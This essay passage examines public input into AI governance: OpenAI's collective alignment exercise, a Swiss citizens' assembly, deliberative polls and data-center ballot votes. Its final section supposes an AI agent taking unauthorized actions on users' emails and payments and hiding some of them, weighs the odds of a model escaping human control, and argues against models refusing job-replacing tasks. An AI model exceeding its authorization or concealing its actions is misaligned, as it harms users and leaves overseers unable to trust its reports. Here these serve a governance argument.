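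OpenAI's largest published exercise concerned the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 prompts. For every prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so that OpenAI could see where people disagreed with its rules.

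People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. If the figure counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would agree with people 50% of the time, so 80% is three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Whether that is good is hard to judge without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other. OpenAI also acknowledges that the AI model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons that have little to do with the Spec.

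The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI used them to draft changes, partly by hand and partly with an AI model, and then reviewed the drafts internally. One adopted change was about political persuasion. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" whatever the topic or candidate. According to the summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the older wording already permitted general persuasive content, so this clarified the policy more than it changed it. The October version also includes an example in which the model criticizes conversion therapy as unscientific, which may be another result of the exercise.

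OpenAI did not do what many participants wanted on two larger points. They favored more political content tailored to individuals, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults, according to OwnYourAI. The Spec still bars tailored political content and still restricts erotica while OpenAI explores how to allow it safely.

OpenAI's refusal on tailored political content is defensible. A participant who looks at one persuasive letter sees nothing alarming, because the danger comes from someone sending ten million of them, each written to exploit its reader's weaknesses. Participants didn't learn this from the exercise. But OpenAI could have explained the problem to the same participants and asked them again. It lists as a limitation that it never checked its final proposals with them. Without that step, nobody can tell whether a company is correcting the public's mistakes or accepting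 only the advice it likes.

The public also had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Users and developers can't override the highest rules, which include those on catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values, but OpenAI's staff still approve the final text.

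### Whether deliberation changes which risks come first

Both companies mostly collected people's reactions one at a time. In a citizens' assembly, a small group chosen partly by lot hears from experts and discusses the issue for several days before it makes proposals. If worries about AI are shallow, this process should change them, and it might also change how people rank the risks.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the most detailed recent example, an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents, of whom 734 completed a survey and 177 were willing to attend for four days. From these volunteers they drew 40 people, balanced as far as possible by age, sex, education, region and politics. The group met over two weekends in November 2025.

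In the survey, 81% were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, 77% about deepfakes and disinformation, 65% about privacy, 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, 59% about job losses and 50% about biased decisions. Concern about uncontrollable AI was almost level with concern about job losses. But when people could choose only two priorities for Swiss policy, 21.3% of all choices went to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI and 9.1% to unemployment and support for workers. Since people made nearly 1.9 choices each, about 40% must have picked the first and 17% the second. Safety teams need to know about differences like this one, which wasn't visible in the ratings.

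The 40 citizens then produced 20 proposals under five headings: the role of the state, access and education, the world of work, traceability, and responsible practices. Work got its own heading even though it had received few votes as a priority in the survey, while privacy, the survey's top priority, did not get one. The participants addressed control over AI most clearly in their general message, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on how far AI systems can decide by themselves.

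This is weak evidence that the order of concerns changed. Survey respondents were asked how worried they were, while assembly members were asked what to do, so work may have got its own heading because people could think of useful proposals about it. With only 40 people, a result near 60% also has a margin of error of about 15 points, far more than the survey's gap between uncontrollable AI and job losses. The 40 also came from the 2.5% of invited residents who were willing to spend two weekends on the subject.

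A Deliberative Poll is better suited to measuring change, because participants answer the same questions before and after deliberating, and a control group answers them without deliberating. For the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado met in October 2025 to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The law doesn't cover generative AI, so their answers can't show how they would rank scams against superintelligence. The lab also runs forums on AI agents with companies, including Meta, and announced a larger one for 2026.

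Earlier Deliberative Polls made people more optimistic about AI in general, but that doesn't show whether discussion changes how they rank the risks. If discussion lowered everyone's concern about all sixteen risks by half a point, the general concern factor would fall but the ranking would stay the same.

Nobody seems to have asked a group to rank the same AI risks before and after deliberation, then compared its rankings with a control group's. Until someone does, claims that an informed public would put extinction first, or would stop worrying about it, are guesses. Some evidence suggests that any change would reflect arguments and not just group pressure. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that support expressed during discussion predicted how a group's opinion would shift, and did so better when speakers justified their positions well. The novelty of the arguments made no such difference.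 But well-justified statements may come mainly from confident, educated speakers whom others would follow anyway.

Citizens' assemblies have so far produced more recommendations than policy. In Ireland, a jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024 and called for strong laws on AI in health care, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a full citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026. A British report covered in University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly.

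### Votes on data centers

More people have had a chance to vote on a data center than will ever sit on such a panel. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures to restrict data center construction. The measures were spread over 10 states, by CNBC's count, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complain of utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

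These results don't show what the whole country thinks, because measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organized. They also can't show what the voters were worried about, since someone who fears for the town's water and someone who fears superintelligence cast the same vote. No ballot in those towns included a question about whether companies should test their models more carefully, or whether an employer may replace its accountants with software. If a zoning measure is the only question about AI that people are asked, they will use it to express their views on other AI issues too.

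The remedy people get then depends on how they objected rather than on what worried them. Blocking a data center protects the town's water, but it doesn't protect an accountant's job if the employer can use the same model through a data center in the next state. Officials could easily misread either kind of voter, offering sound barriers and cheaper electricity to people who object to AI itself, or treating a vote about water as a judgment on AI.

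Researchers could separate worry about AI from worry about power and water by comparing these votes on data centers with votes on other projects that need as much of both, such as a large factory. If towns reject data centers much more often than similar factories, the difference probably comes from feelings about AI or its owners. These votes are at least more serious than answers to a pollster, and they had consequences, unlike the promises to sign a petition in Battiston and colleagues' experiment.

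### Accepting a risk on behalf of others

A town that can refuse a data center has no such power over the release of a dangerous model. Slovic's 1987 review cites the engineer Chauncey Starr's estimate that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with the same benefits. The exact factor is open to dispute, but if anything like it holds for AI, a risk that a company's staff willingly accept for themselves could be far too high for people who had no say.

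Surveying a representative panel doesn't fully solve the problem of consent. Suppose 90 of 100 panel members would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for cures for several cancers. The other ten would bear the same risk. Doctors deal with this problem by asking each patient, but a catastrophe that affects everyone can't be limited to those who agreed to the risk. A company that surveys a panel therefore gets evidence about what people would accept, but it hasn't obtained consent from everyone else.

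Democracies usually leave such decisions to elected governments, which voters can remove. The Swiss respondents seemed to want that too. 10% had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 57% for universities. When asked who should have primary responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government and 6% chose the technology companies, though 27% didn't know. If people in other countries feel the same way, the results of public input exercises should go to legislators and regulators as well as to the companies that pay for them.

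### Turning two slogans into questions

"Keep AI under human control" and "protect jobs" had almost equal support in the AP-NORC poll, but an engineer couldn't work out what to build from either one. *C3AI* cites research showing that a few general principles about the good of humanity can make a model fairly harmless, but that specific principles are better for steering the details of its behavior. So the slogans need to become questions about particular cases, with the trade-offs included.

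Take control first, and an AI agent that handles email, files and payments for a million people, doing one task a day for each. Suppose engineers find that it does something its user never authorized in one task out of 1,000. An extra check would cut this to one in 10,000 but delay every task by 30 seconds. The check would prevent 900 unauthorized actions a day and cost about 8,300 hours of waiting, or

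8,300 ÷ 900 ≈ 9 hours

for each action prevented. A panel can say whether that is worth it. Most people would probably refuse if the typical unauthorized action were a file in the wrong folder, and agree if it were a payment to a stranger.

The panel might therefore decide that the agent must stop and ask before doing anything it can't undo, but may do everything else without asking. Engineers could then sort actions by whether a user can reverse them, make the agent pause before the irreversible ones, and test how often it fails to pause. OpenAI's Model Spec already instructs models to avoid irreversible actions while also getting tasks done quickly, but it leaves the balance to judgement. A panel could say where that balance should lie, but not whether the figure of one in 1,000 is right. The engineers won't know either if the agent hides some of its unauthorized actions.

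The panel needs conditional questions about a catastrophic loss of control, because no one has a reliable failure rate. Suppose a new model would bring benefits that include faster medical research. Would members accept its release if independent evaluators put the chance of its escaping human control at one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100? The evaluators would then have to judge whether the model's risk is below the panel's limit. If their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, the panel would also have to decide whose estimate to use, or whether the disagreement is a reason to wait. Whoever writes these questions has a lot of influence over the answers, so supporters and opponents of the release should both approve the wording.

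"Protect jobs" is harder for engineers to use, because employers decide what happens to a job after the model finishes its work, as in Sanders and Schneier's example of the doctors. Training models to refuse any task that might replace a worker would make them nearly useless, and it would save few jobs because employers could switch to another company's model.

Engineers can help with parts of the public concern about jobs. They can measure how many of an occupation's core tasks a new model can do, and a panel could decide how long before release the company should publish the results. Three months' notice might be enough for a union to open negotiations but not for a translator to learn another trade. A panel could also name the jobs in which people want a human even when the machine is as good, such as telling a patient that they have cancer. Developers could then make their tools assist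 the people in those jobs by default rather than replace them. Economists would need to study whether notice periods save any jobs, and legislators would need to decide who should pay for retraining.

The last step for both slogans should be to bring the panel back. Members would watch the finished agent handle twenty new cases and mark those in which it didn't do what they had meant. If they marked many, the engineers would have to find out whether the agent had broken the rule or followed a rule that didn't match what the panel wanted.
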